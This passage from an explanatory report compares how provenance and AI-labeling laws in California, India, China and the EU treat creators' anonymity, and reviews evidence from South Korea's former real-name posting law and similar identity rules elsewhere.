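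The two problems need different remedies. A program could leave identity off until the user turns it on, and show the name at every export. C2PA could require this of products it certifies through its conformance program, even though another group wrote the identity assertion. The contract is harder to fix. A distributor could ask for credentials only on the finished film, and accept the production company's name in place of the film-maker's. This protects her in a company with 40 employees, but if she works alone, the company's name identifies her.

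C2PA has no technical way to tell whether someone chose to use credentials or was forced to. WITNESS points out that, without any change to the specifications, a government could make journalists register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. Their files would look the same as those of a photographer who registered voluntarily.

Pressure to give a name can also come from uses that the designers never planned. According to WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*, in October 2026 WITNESS and Digital Medusa urged the European Commission not to use C2PA for copyright management because this could endanger creators' anonymity and safety. Managing copyright requires some way to reach the owner. If Content Credentials became the normal way to claim ownership of a picture, people who wanted payment would have a strong reason to attach their names, and those who feared being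 traced would have to give up payment to stay anonymous.

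## California, India, China and the EU: what provenance laws require

A film distributor can require credentials in a contract, but a government can require them of anyone who sells cameras or runs a platform. California, India, China and the EU all had provenance rules in force by December 2026. The rules differ mainly in who has to act, and none of them treats a missing credential as proof that a file is fabricated.

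| | Company behind the AI system | Camera maker | Platform | Person who posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Hidden label on output, since August 2026 | Disclosure by default on new devices, from 2028 | Show provenance data and don't strip it, from 2027 | No duty |
| India | Label and permanent metadata, since February 2026, if the company counts as an "intermediary" | No duty | Ask users about AI, check their answers and label AI content, since February 2026 | Answer the platform's question |
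| China | Visible and hidden labels, since September 2025 | No duty | Look for labels and add its own, since September 2025 | Declare AI content |
| EU | Machine-readable mark on output, since August 2026 | No duty | No duty under the AI Act's marking rules | Disclose deepfakes, but only in professional use |

Only California regulates cameras. The laws in India, China and the EU concern AI content, so under them an ordinary photo with no metadata is just a file that nobody has marked as AI.

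### California's labels for AI output

SB 942, a 2024 California law, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. They must put a "latent" disclosure, which software can detect but people don't readily notice, in the images, video and audio their systems produce. As far as feasible, it must convey the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). Companies must also offer users an optional visible label. Lawmakers postponed the law's start from January to 2 August 2026, so these duties are now in force.

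Each company must also give the public a free tool that detects its own system's output. The tool may show "system provenance data" but not "personal provenance data", and the company may not keep personal data from files that people submit. System data describes the type of device or service, or the content's authenticity, and nobody could reasonably connect it to a particular user. Personal data includes personal information and any unique detail of a device or service that somebody could reasonably connect to a particular user. For example, a camera's model name is system data, while its serial number would normally be personal data.

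A viewer can't tell who made an AI image from its unique identifier, but the AI company may have a log that connects the identifier to an account.

### What platforms may not strip

The California Legislature's *AB-853 California AI Transparency Act* (2025) extends provenance rules to platforms from 1 January 2027. It covers social media, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million unique monthly users. They must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, show users whether a file has any, name the AI system or device that made it, and let people inspect the system provenance data. Where technically feasible, they also may not knowingly strip system provenance data or a digital signature.

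Personal provenance data has no such protection, so a platform can still remove the coordinates of somebody's home. But the act excludes anything inside a digital signature from personal provenance data, and it defines a digital signature as a method that "identifies the user or entity that attests to the information". If a photographer signs with a certificate in their own name, the name counts as part of the signature and the platform may not knowingly remove it, which could matter a great deal to people who want to stay anonymous.

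Lawmakers had a practical reason for the exception, since a checking tool needs the certificate to verify the signature. The rule binds only platforms, so the photographer can still delete the manifest before uploading the file. But some people have unknowingly relied on platforms to strip their metadata, and they will lose part of that protection. A platform that wants to remove one revealing assertion from a manifest will have to redact it and sign a new claim. Deleting the whole manifest would be easier but would also remove the system data.

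An earlier version of the bill, from April 2025, would have exposed more because it required platforms to retain "any available provenance data", including personal data.

The act forbids stripping credentials but doesn't expressly require them to remain valid. A platform that shrinks a photo could therefore attach the old manifest to the smaller version, which would then fail a viewer's check. The act also doesn't cover ordinary news sites or the delivery networks that serve their images.

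Only California's Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for the penalty, which is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted just one violation per day, a platform that stripped credentials for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which is probably less than a large platform would spend on signing every resized copy.

### What a camera must embed, and how its owner can refuse

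The device rule applies to cameras, phones and voice recorders that a manufacturer first produces for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028. The manufacturer must embed disclosures by default and give the user "the option to include" a latent disclosure of the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date. The disclosure doesn't have to include a serial number, a location or the owner's name.

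The rule most naturally means that the disclosure starts switched on and the owner may switch it off. TechNet's *Floor Alert*, which presents an industry coalition's opposition to the bill, also describes the rule as provenance by default "with opt-out functionality". But the act doesn't specify where the switch should be or how a manufacturer should explain it. The film-maker in WITNESS's scenario also had a switch, but it was in an advanced settings panel she had never opened. Google's always-on signing, by contrast, arguably gives a phone's owner no option at all, because the phone signs every picture.

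The April 2025 version only required manufacturers to let users turn provenance on. Having it on by default will probably do more for adoption than anything else in the act, since most people never change their settings. But if nearly all genuine photos from a 2028 phone reach viewers with the disclosure, a viewer who knows that an unsigned photo came from that phone has good reason to suspect it. Owners who turn the disclosure off, as the law allows, may therefore have their genuine photos doubted.

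### Photos that are labeled neither "fake" nor "real"

*California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, says the state's plan is to "label all GenAI content 'fake,' label a significant portion of real content 'real,'" and show the labels prominently online.

Knowing whether an image came from an AI system or a camera doesn't settle whether it is fabricated. An AI-generated Christmas card isn't fabricated, because it doesn't pass for a record of anything. A photo of two actors staging a street fight could carry an accurate camera disclosure even though the fight isn't real. The committee warns that the labels themselves are also fallible, because people can remove watermarks with screenshot tools, compression or photo editors, and can run a real picture through an AI system to get it marked as AI.

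The plan also leaves a lot of media with neither label. Unlabeled genuine media includes photos from older devices, scans from archives, screenshots and anything from an owner who opted out. Unlabeled fabricated media includes output from AI systems with fewer than a million users, AI images whose labels somebody removed, and fakes that people make without AI. From January 2027, websites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly offer ones that leave out the disclosures, but someone who runs a model at home can try to disable its disclosures.

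Suppose that in 2030 half of genuine photos come from devices the law covers, 80% of those are taken with the disclosure switched on, and three quarters of the disclosures reach the viewer. Then 30% of genuine photos arrive with a "real" label. Suppose also that 60% of fabrications arrive with a "fake" label. Of 1,000 photos, 100 of them fabricated, 40 fabricated and 630 genuine ones have no label. Only 6% of the unlabeled photos are fabricated, compared with 10% of all the photos, so a missing label should make the viewer less suspicious. If the two rates are swapped, with labels on 60% of genuine photos and 30% of fabrications, 16% of the unlabeled photos are fabricated.

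The lack of a label could count for or against a photo, depending on which kind of label survives better, and viewers will rarely know which does. Even if 16% of unlabeled photos were fake, treating them all as fake would be wrong about five times out of six. The act doesn't tell anyone to do that, but it requires the interface to make clear whether provenance data is available, and a platform might meet that duty by printing "no provenance data" under a witness's video.

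### Why California stopped waiting for volunteers

The case for a mandate is that voluntary adoption has stalled because camera makers, publishers and platforms have each waited for the others. Under a law, all large platforms can be made to pay for adoption at the same time, so none is disadvantaged by going first, and camera makers can be assured that their signatures will survive upload. Signing could also become common enough to sustain itself.

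This argument seems strongest for the ban on stripping, which burdens large companies and doesn't require anyone to sign anything. It is weaker for cameras, because a default changes how viewers should treat people who refuse it. It also depends on which harm a legislator has in mind. The committee's analysis describes fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students that circulated at a California middle school in 2024. A "fake" label might help such a student convince people that the picture isn't her, but it wouldn't take the picture down or identify who made it.

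TechNet's coalition argued that the bill was premature, since C2PA was still developing its standard and SB 942 had not yet taken effect. It also objected that the rules would raise costs for devices sold to businesses and that they left unclear who is liable when somebody later modifies a file. Lawmakers partly addressed the first objection by delaying the start dates and requiring only what is feasible under widely adopted standards. The objection about business devices is a good one, because a factory that uses a camera to inspect bottles has little need to prove anything to the public, yet the act's broad definition appears to include that camera.

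Copyright owners feared that AB 853 would encourage piracy, because it lets a platform satisfy the inspection rule by offering a download of the content with its provenance data attached. AB 2713, a 2026 bill, would let users download the provenance data without the content, in a format that nobody could easily attach to an unrelated file. It would also extend the ban on stripping provenance data to files that users download from a platform. The committee's proposed text would require platforms to look for provenance data "otherwise associated with" a file, which could include a stored manifest that a watermark leads to.

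According to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026), the committee approved the bill 15–0, and by late April 2026 the bill had reached its third reading, when the full Assembly votes, with no registered opposition. The bill would not move any duty from the platform to the person who posts.

### India's identifiers and user declarations

India's rules took effect on 20 February 2026, ten days after the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued them, as Bar and Bench (2026) reported. They cover audio and visual content created or altered by computer so that it appears authentic. Plain text and routine edits, such as brightening a photo or adding subtitles to a video, don't need a label.

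The rules apply to "intermediaries", the legal term for services that host or transmit other people's content. An intermediary whose service can create or spread synthetic content must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata or another technical marker, including a unique identifier. It may not enable anyone to remove the label or markers. According to Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), the markers should make it possible to identify the intermediary's computer resource. This is the tool or service; the rule doesn't expressly require the identifier to name the user. A minister told parliament in August that labels and "traceable metadata" were meant to help users recognize synthetic material, as reported in IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

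WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) argues that this identifier could permanently tie a file to a platform without recording what the AI did, for example when a human rights organization subtitles its footage with a generative tool. The rules also don't require an open standard or a cryptographic signature, so one platform may be unable to read another's metadata, and nobody can tell whether someone has altered it. Its privacy objection is that nothing prevents the government from making companies match identifiers to user accounts. C2PA doesn't remove this risk, since whoever issues a certificate can often recognize it, but its specification does address redaction and consent.

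The largest social platforms must also ask users, before each upload, whether the content is synthetic, and then check the answer with technical measures such as metadata analysis and automated detection. A platform that knowingly lets unlabeled synthetic content through can lose its legal immunity for what users post. Nishith Desai Associates expect platforms to treat a false declaration as a breach of their terms, so the user could lose their account.

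Checking users' answers is the difficult part, because a genuine video from an ordinary phone has no metadata to confirm it. Suppose a platform receives a million uploads a day and 2% are synthetic. If its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 18,000 synthetic files and 9,800 genuine ones, so more than a third of the users it contradicts will have told the truth. WITNESS points out that the rules give them no notice and no way to appeal. Tech Policy Press' *India Bets on AI Detection. Every Regulator Should Watch What Happens Next* describes an authentic photo of a protest in Tehran that somebody had edited with a software tool. Opponents used AI detection results to discredit the photo, although a record of the edit would have kept the original verifiable.

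A rule from the same February package suggests how platforms behave under this kind of pressure. It requires the largest platforms to find and block exact copies of material they have already removed on legal grounds. Sinha (2026), in *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*, reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the increase to automated detection of identical copies. A petition by an official of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of an opposition party, lists blocked posts, including birthday wishes and a wedding invitation. Jha (2026), in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court*, reports that one post, about a lecture at the University of Chicago, disappeared and came back the same day. The court has adjourned the case until 18 January. These takedowns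 did not involve missing credentials, but a platform that risks its immunity over unlabeled AI content has a similar reason to label or block too much.

### India's power to name a user

India's rules also cover prohibited content, such as sexual images of people who haven't consented and deceptive depictions of real people or events. Platforms must warn users that making it "may lead to" several penalties, including the platform finding out who they are and telling the complainant. The complainant must be a victim or someone acting for one, and the disclosure must be "in accordance with applicable law".

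*Regulating Artificially Generated Media* (Nanda, 2026) describes this as mandatory disclosure without judicial or executive oversight. The wording is softer than that, since "may lead to" and "applicable law" leave room to argue that the clause only warns of powers that exist elsewhere. But another clause directs platforms to take appropriate action against violations, including these measures, so a cautious company could decide it is safer to hand over the name. WITNESS reads the clause as permission to disclose, and objects that the user gets no notice beforehand and no chance to contest the claim.

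The clause offers the teenager in the earlier example the name of the classmate who made the fake, which California's labels don't provide. That is a serious argument for it. But an official in a genuine video of a beating could also call the video a deepfake, claim to be its victim and ask who posted it. The platform would then have to decide whether the video was synthetic, using the same detectors. WITNESS wants a judge to authorize each disclosure. If courts could act within days, the teenager would still learn the name, and the official would have to convince a judge rather than a nervous compliance department.

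*SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules* (2026), from the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, raises the concern that sharing users' details could eventually lead to accounts tied to identity documents and a registry of users. The February rules don't require either. In March the ministry proposed further changes, including data retention rules and AI labels that stay visible throughout a video. By August, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026), it was considering bringing in one proposal separately, which would make platforms follow its advisories and guidelines or risk legal action. That might let the ministry tighten what platforms must do without amending the rules each time.

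### How Chinese platforms classify a file without metadata

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must add visible labels to many kinds of output and write a hidden label into each file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a content number. When somebody posts a file, platforms check for the hidden label and act according to what they find.

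| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata that marks the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares that it is AI-generated | The content may be AI-generated |
| No such metadata and no declaration, but a visible AI label or other traces of generation | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |
| None of these | Nothing |

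Among the rules in these four laws, the one in the third row comes closest to making an unmarked file suspect. But the suspicion comes from the traces of AI, and a file with no metadata, declaration or traces gets no warning. The missing metadata is an AI label rather than a camera's credential, so an honest photographer isn't expected to have it. The photographer's risk is that a detector could wrongly find traces of AI in a real picture, as Google's did with the British politicians' images.

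China also places duties on people who post content. Anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels. A user may ask an AI service for output without a visible label, which leaves viewers with less information about the file. The service must then explain the user's responsibilities and keep more information about the user, by logging who received the file and storing that log for at least six months.

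### The EU's machine-readable mark

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the systems' output, including text, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Systems that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The article has applied since 2 August 2026. Lawmakers agreed in May to give companies until 2 December to add the marks for systems already on the market, and that deadline has also passed.

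The article separately requires "deployers", who use an AI system under their own authority, to disclose that a deepfake is artificial, with a lighter duty for evidently artistic or satirical work. But the act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a teenager who makes a deepfake of a classmate at home does not have to disclose it under this rule, although other laws may apply.

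Article 50 places no duties on camera makers and gives unmarked photos no special status. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply with the marking and disclosure duties. WITNESS asked for the code to keep personally identifiable information out of provenance data by default and to leave control of such data with rights-holders. It also wanted a "recipe" showing how people and AI had each contributed to a file. The required mark amounts to a bare "made by AI" flag, as WITNESS complained when the final code appeared. That is a poor result for anyone who wants to know how a picture was made, but a bare flag can't expose the person who made it. EU data protection law still applies to any personal data a company adds beyond the required minimum.

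The code therefore protects privacy partly by calling for very little information. California requires more and tries to separate data about the system from data about the person, which works only as long as the two stay separate.

### How a duty on files can become a duty on people

Connecting a file to a person doesn't require changing a provenance standard. An AI company puts a unique identifier in an image, as California, India and China all expect in some form. The company's log links the identifier to an account, and the account has a phone number or a payment card. Each record may have an innocent purpose, such as billing, but a government that can demand all of them can trace the image to a name.

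California's camera rule is further from identifying the photographer, because a manufacturer's name, a model and a time fit thousands of people. But the disclosure is easy to fake unless the device signs it, and whoever issued the certificate behind the signature may be able to trace it. A later legislature could also require the serial number with a short amendment. The rule remains a duty on manufacturers because users can opt out. If lawmakers removed the opt-out, everyone who bought a new phone would have to sign their photos or stop using its camera.

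User declarations create the strongest pressure toward identification. Regulators can find a company that fails to label its output, but a person who falsely declares that a video is real may be known only by a username, and can open another account if the platform closes the first. A government that wants such declarations to be true will eventually want to know who made them. China already requires platforms to verify their users' real identities, so the authorities can find the people covered by its declaration rule.

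## South Korea's real-name law: what happened when posting required identity

From July 2007 to August 2012, South Koreans had to verify their identity before posting on the country's largest websites. The law covered pictures and video as well as text, but almost all the research is about written comments. It is the best-documented real-name rule because South Korea is a democracy, where researchers could compare posts from before and after the law took effect, and citizens could challenge it in court.

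### How websites checked who was posting

South Korea first adopted a real-name rule in 2004, for election-related websites. Incumbent politicians worried about how unregulated online speech might affect results, according to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*. Support for a wider rule grew after several cases of online harassment around 2005. *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012) describes one in which a witness posted photos of a subway passenger who had refused to clean up after her dog. Within days, strangers had identified her and were asking about her relatives. The photos were apparently genuine, and the harm came from how people used them.

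According to the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2012), the wider law first applied to portals with at least 300,000 daily users and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153.

To post, a user typically entered their name and resident registration number, which South Korean citizens receive at birth. A credit-rating agency confirmed that the two matched. The site had to keep the verification record for as long as the post stayed up and for six months afterward. A site that defied an order to verify its users could be fined up to 30 million won, or about $26,000.

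Most sites still displayed only a nickname, so users could remain anonymous to the public. The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission (KCC), argued in court that the law therefore left anonymous expression intact. But users were no longer anonymous to the website, and they had little anonymity from the state because investigators could ask the website for its records. K.S. Park, who testified as an expert in the case, writes in Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023) that investigators obtained such data on a huge scale every year, without warrants and without telling the people concerned.

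### Whether people became more polite

The KCC's own figures showed little improvement. Malicious comments fell from 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 to 13.0% a year later, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012).

Cho and Kim found a larger effect. They collected about two million posts from the politics board of a major portal, where people used nicknames, and a smaller set from a newspaper's forum, which already displayed real names. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect. For comparison, they repeated the count around the end of July 2006.

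| Forum and year | Posts with swear words, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Portal with nicknames, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Portal with nicknames, 2006 (no law) | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Newspaper with real names, 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Newspaper with real names, 2006 (no law) | 6.88% | 5.17% |

Swearing fell on the portal but hardly changed on the newspaper forum, where the law made little difference to how identifiable people were. This would be expected if verification made people more careful. But swearing on the newspaper forum fell even more in 2006, when there was no new law, so a drop as large as the portal's can happen for other reasons.

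The law also doesn't seem to have made people who already swore online less likely to do so again. Of 199 portal users who swore in the month before it took effect, 32% swore again in the month after. The figure for the same period in 2006 was 30%.

Woo, Nah and Choi (2010) compared posts on a well-known community portal before and after the law. Insults and swearing decreased in replies but not in the posts that started discussions. The decrease came from replies to abusive posts, so the law may have stopped some arguments from escalating. According to Cho and Kim, the study covered only the ten days before and the ten days after the change.

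Cho and Kwon (2015) report the result least favorable to the law in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*. They analyzed 13,219 comments on 26 news sites during the two-week election campaign of spring 2012. The government had already announced that it would repeal the law, and 21 of the sites were not verifying users. Abusive language appeared in 18.1% of comments on the sites that still verified identity and in 11.5% of those on the other sites.

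The evidence does not establish that verification made people ruder. Cho and Kwon treat compliance as random, but each site chose whether to comply, and a site with an abuse problem had more reason to keep checking identities. The sites also had different users. People who left at least ten comments wrote 48% of the comments on the verifying sites and 21% on the others.

Cho and Kwon also found abuse in 10.7% of comments from people who logged in with a social media account, which displayed their profile, and in 17.0% of comments from those who didn't. People may care more about what their friends can see than about what a website has on file. But commenters chose how to log in, and those planning to insult a politician may have avoided showing their profile.

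Verification probably reduced swearing a little on some boards. None of these researchers measured whether posts were true, which matters more for photographs.

### Who stopped posting

In the first three weeks of the law, posts on the portal Cho and Kim studied fell from 462 to 388 a day, or 16%. In the same weeks of 2006, they had risen slightly. The number of people posting fell only from 122 to 117 a day, so most people kept posting but did so less often. Over six months, posting more than doubled, but there was a presidential election in December 2007, and Cho and Kim attribute such swings mainly to political events.

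On the portal, 31% of those who posted in the month before the law posted again in the month after, compared with 37% in 2006. On the newspaper forum, the share rose from 43% to 54%.

Cho and Kim report that occasional users dropped out while heavy users stayed. Their calculation doesn't really support this, because it compares people who posted once in 2007 with all posters in 2006, and people who post once are less likely to return in any year. Woo and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with fewer people writing more than five posts a day and more people writing less than one. They also found that people deleted more of their posts. Both teams agree, though, that the law discouraged some posting at first.

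Both may underestimate the effect of having to give a name for the first time. Cho and Kim mention in a footnote that most large sites already verified identity at registration, so existing members didn't have to do anything when the law took effect. Anyone who objected to giving their number may never have joined.

The law shut out some foreigners and overseas Koreans altogether because they had no resident registration number and could not pass the usual identity check. A foreign worker who had filmed an accident at a Korean factory, for example, might have had no practical way to post the video on a Korean portal.

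### Moves to foreign websites

In April 2009, Google disabled uploads and comments on YouTube's Korean site instead of verifying users' identities. Koreans could still post by changing their country setting. *Google Avoids Regulations, Korean Portals Not So Lucky* (Kim, 2009) reports that the other 152 sites covered by the law complied.

YouTube's share of the time Koreans spent on video sites rose from 36% in May 2009 to 43% in June, while its Korean rival Pandora TV's fell from 41% to 34%, according to Korea Information Society's *Korean Netizens Flock to YouTube, Making it Number One* (2009). Over the five years from 2008, Pandora TV's share fell from 42% to 4% and YouTube's rose from 2% to 74%. Asia Economy's *Political Circles Snapping at Every Opportunity* attributes part of this shift to the real-name law, but not all of it. YouTube was growing quickly in countries with no such law,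 and smartphones arrived in the same years.

Some people left because of surveillance in general. Kim interviewed an office worker who had moved his blog to a Google service he disliked, although the law didn't cover blogs. The worker mentioned new government rules. He was writing soon after prosecutors charged Park Dae-sung with spreading false rumors. Park had criticized economic policy under the name Minerva, and a court acquitted him that April. A real-name rule is likely to frighten more people in a country that prosecutes its critics, and it is hard to separate the effect of the rule from that of the prosecutions.

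### The theft of 35 million users' records

In July 2011 hackers stole the records of about 35 million users of the Nate portal and the social network Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. Yoon (2011) reported in The Korea Times that the records included names, phone numbers, email addresses, and encrypted passwords and resident registration numbers. Until 2017, South Koreans generally could not get a new registration number.

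The real-name law, often blamed for this breach, seems to have made it worse, as Cooper argues in *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users*. But the law did not create the databases. Portals had been collecting registration numbers for years, including for email and blogs, which the law didn't cover. Without the law, hackers could probably have stolen many of the same records.

The law required websites to keep verification records, which gave them a reason not to delete the data they held. It also made stolen identities more useful, because anyone with another person's name and number could pass the check and post as that person. The breach therefore weakened the system meant to make people accountable.

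The government announced within weeks that it would scrap the system, according to Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011). In April 2012 it announced a general ban on collecting resident registration numbers, with phone numbers and digital signatures among the alternatives, according to The Korea Times' *Gov‘t to ban collecting resident registration numbers* (2012).

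### Why the Constitutional Court struck the law down

The news website Media Today and three people who had tried to comment anonymously brought the case. On 23 August 2012 the judges unanimously ruled for them.

The Constitutional Court accepted much of the government's argument. It held that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim and that verification was a suitable means, because people who can be traced have reason to be careful and victims need to know whom to sue. It also rejected the claim that the law was censorship, because nobody examined the content of posts before they appeared.

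The court struck down the law because the government had less intrusive ways to achieve the same aim. Police could trace offenders through IP addresses, websites could take down or block harmful posts, and courts could punish the author or award damages. A determined offender could also get around verification by using somebody else's number. The court objected that the law "treats citizens as if they are all potential wrongdoers" for the convenience of investigators.

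The judges also found that the harm outweighed the benefit. The KCC's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory posts. Users had moved to foreign sites, and social networks were exempt. People unsure what the law prohibited might not post at all, and the stored data could leak or reach investigators who wanted it for another purpose.

Although the court protected people from having to identify themselves before posting, it assumed that the state could usually trace them afterwards by IP address. That balance is sensible for insults between neighbors, but it offers less protection to somebody who has filmed a police officer beating a prisoner, because the police may be the ones looking for them.

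In 2021 the court also struck down the rule for news sites during election campaigns, in the *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*. But in 2022 it voted 5–4 to uphold identity checks on public institutions' message boards, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. So the court objects to a general duty on private websites, not to every identity check.

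### What China has made visible

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires online services to verify the identity of users who publish information. Ordinary accounts can keep the owner's name hidden from other users. At the end of October 2023, large platforms including Weibo and WeChat announced that popular accounts covering subjects such as politics and finance, generally those with more than 500,000 followers, would have to display their owners' legal names. The Korean law had mostly let users keep their names hidden from one another.

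No study of comparable quality shows how displaying those names affected criticism, but there is good evidence about an earlier change. On 28 April 2022, Weibo suddenly began showing each user's province, or their country if they were abroad. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (Yang and Xu, 2025) examines this change using comments on 165 government and media accounts. Yang and Xu were already recording the comments every five minutes, so they captured many before censors deleted them.

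Officials had presented location labels as a defense against misinformation and foreign interference, but comments from overseas users didn't decline. On international topics, they briefly rose from 0.41 to 0.78 per post. Comments from domestic users on posts that mentioned a Chinese province fell from 8.21 to 0.42 per post, and a smaller share of them were critical. People from other provinces, who had written much of the criticism, mostly stopped commenting.

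Yang and Xu attribute this to hostility from other users more than to fear of the state. Insults about people's home regions increased sharply, and users who feared punishment should have been most cautious about their own province. Comments from people in the province initially fell by 92%, almost as much as the 93% fall among outsiders, which weakens this evidence a little, but local people soon came back. Under either explanation, displaying users' provinces was enough to silence criticism, even without their names.

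Other research on China partly supports the accountability argument. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares two investment platforms that introduced real-name verification at different times, and finds that the quality of information improved on the one that had adopted it. People who give stock tips have a reputation to protect, and readers can check the tips against the market. But *The Impact of Anonymity*, by Li and Hui, examines 1.9 million posts on three forums and finds that the 2017 rules reduced piracy only briefly before it rose.

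### New identity rules and who learns the name

Several governments have returned to the idea. A Vietnamese decree in force since 25 December 2024 requires people to verify their accounts with a phone number or national ID number before they can post or comment on social networks. In September 2026 Indonesia was considering linking social media accounts to national ID cards (McConvey, 2026, *Indonesia considers linking social media accounts to national ID cards*). The Philippine government wants Meta to accept the national ID when it verifies accounts. A computer professionals' union objects that this could link people's government identities to their accounts (Geronimo, 2026, *DICT bid to require National ID to social media*). Accepting an ID is much milder than requiring one, although an option can later become a requirement.

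The Australian state of Victoria has proposed a narrower measure than South Korea's real-name law. A tribunal could order a platform to reveal who runs an anonymous account accused of vilification, but people could still post without identifying themselves first (Stan, 2026, *Victoria proposes forcing social media platforms to unmask anonymous accounts*).

These rules differ in who learns the name.

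| Rule | What the public sees | What the platform knows | How the state can learn the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2007–2012 | Usually a nickname | A verified identity | By asking the website |
| China, most accounts | A nickname and a location | A verified identity | By asking the platform |
| China, prominent accounts since 2023 | A legal name | A verified identity | By looking at the account |
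| China's optional online ID, since July 2025 | Usually a nickname | Normally a code in place of the name | It issues the code |
| Vietnam | Usually a nickname | A phone or ID number | By asking the platform |
| Victoria's proposal | Usually a nickname | Whatever the user has supplied | Through a tribunal's order |

China's optional online ID protects people from a leak like the one at Nate, because platforms don't need to store their names. It doesn't protect them from the government, which runs the system.

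### The case for anonymous dissent

The US Supreme Court has twice protected anonymous leaflets. In *Talley v. California* (1960), Los Angeles had fined a man for handing out leaflets that didn't name the people responsible or give their addresses. The leaflets urged a boycott of businesses that sold goods from companies with discriminatory hiring practices. The city argued that it needed names to catch fraud and libel, but its ban covered every leaflet. The court struck down the ban, noting that persecuted groups throughout history had been able to criticize their oppressors only anonymously.

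Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for unsigned leaflets against a school tax. She was in no obvious danger, but in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the court protected her too. It reasoned that an author may want to avoid retaliation or social pressure, or may want readers to judge an argument without knowing who made it. The court added that the name of a private citizen unknown to readers does little to help them evaluate a leaflet.

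These cases limit governments, so a private platform may still require real names. They also concern arguments, which readers can judge for themselves. A photo of a beating is offered as evidence that something happened, so people have better reason to want to know who is vouching for it, though the person who took it may also have more to fear than McIntyre did.

### The case for accountability

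Anonymity also protects people who harm others. Justice Scalia, dissenting in *McIntyre*, argued that it makes wrongdoing easier by removing accountability. The teenager in the earlier example, whose classmates made a fake video of her, needs more than a nickname to sue them. If the platform has only a throwaway email address and an IP address from a public network, a court order may not reveal who posted the video. The Korean law addressed this problem by requiring platforms to collect names before any harm occurred. A system like Victoria's can't identify the poster if the platform never had the name.

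Choi, Choi and Lee (2012), in *Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea*, used a survey to assess the Korean rule and judged it a partial success with public backing. After the singer Sulli died in 2019, following years of online abuse, members of parliament proposed bringing back some form of identification.

Requiring people to give their names is easiest to justify in cases of fraud, because a buyer who pays for goods that never arrive needs someone to pursue. EU law requires online marketplaces to collect traders' identities, which affects only people who have chosen to do business there.

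To judge foreign influence, readers mainly need to know where an account operates. In November 2025 X began displaying the country in which accounts are based, and people soon found popular accounts that posed as American but were run from abroad. Some of the locations were wrong, and Weibo's experience suggests that such labels can also silence people they weren't aimed at. A foreign intelligence service can buy or steal a verified identity, while an ordinary critic usually has only their own.

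Narrow rules seem to give victims much of what they need at less risk to everyone else. *Identifying the Problem* (2009), an early critique of the Korean system, proposed letting each portal choose whether to verify users and putting more emphasis on civil lawsuits for defamation. Some victims would still not learn the offender's name, because police cannot always trace an offender.

### From comments to photographs

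Comment sections are an imperfect guide to what would happen if people had to identify themselves to post photographs. Researchers can count swear words automatically, but not fabricated pictures. A commenter who leaves one forum can post the same opinion on another, while a witness may have the only recording of an event.

The Korean experience suggests that some honest people would stay silent. Nobody has measured how often a real-name rule deters forgers or honest people from posting photographs, but suppose 1,000 people each have a photo to post, and 100 of the photos are fabricated. If the rule deters half of the forgers and a quarter of the honest photographers, 50 fabricated photos and 675 genuine ones remain. The chance that a given photo is fabricated falls from 10% to about 7%, so the site looks more trustworthy, but the public loses 225 genuine photos along with the 50 fakes. If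 the rule deterred only one honest photographer in 50, it would remove the same 50 fakes and only 18 genuine photos, which many people would accept.

Neither a verified name nor a valid signature makes a picture true. The account holder may have found the picture elsewhere, believed a false caption or used a stolen identity. For a stranger's photo, knowing whether a camera captured the scene would usually help more than knowing who posted it, and a device could in principle certify the capture without identifying its owner.

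## Apple's Reference Image: proving a photo came from a camera without naming the photographer

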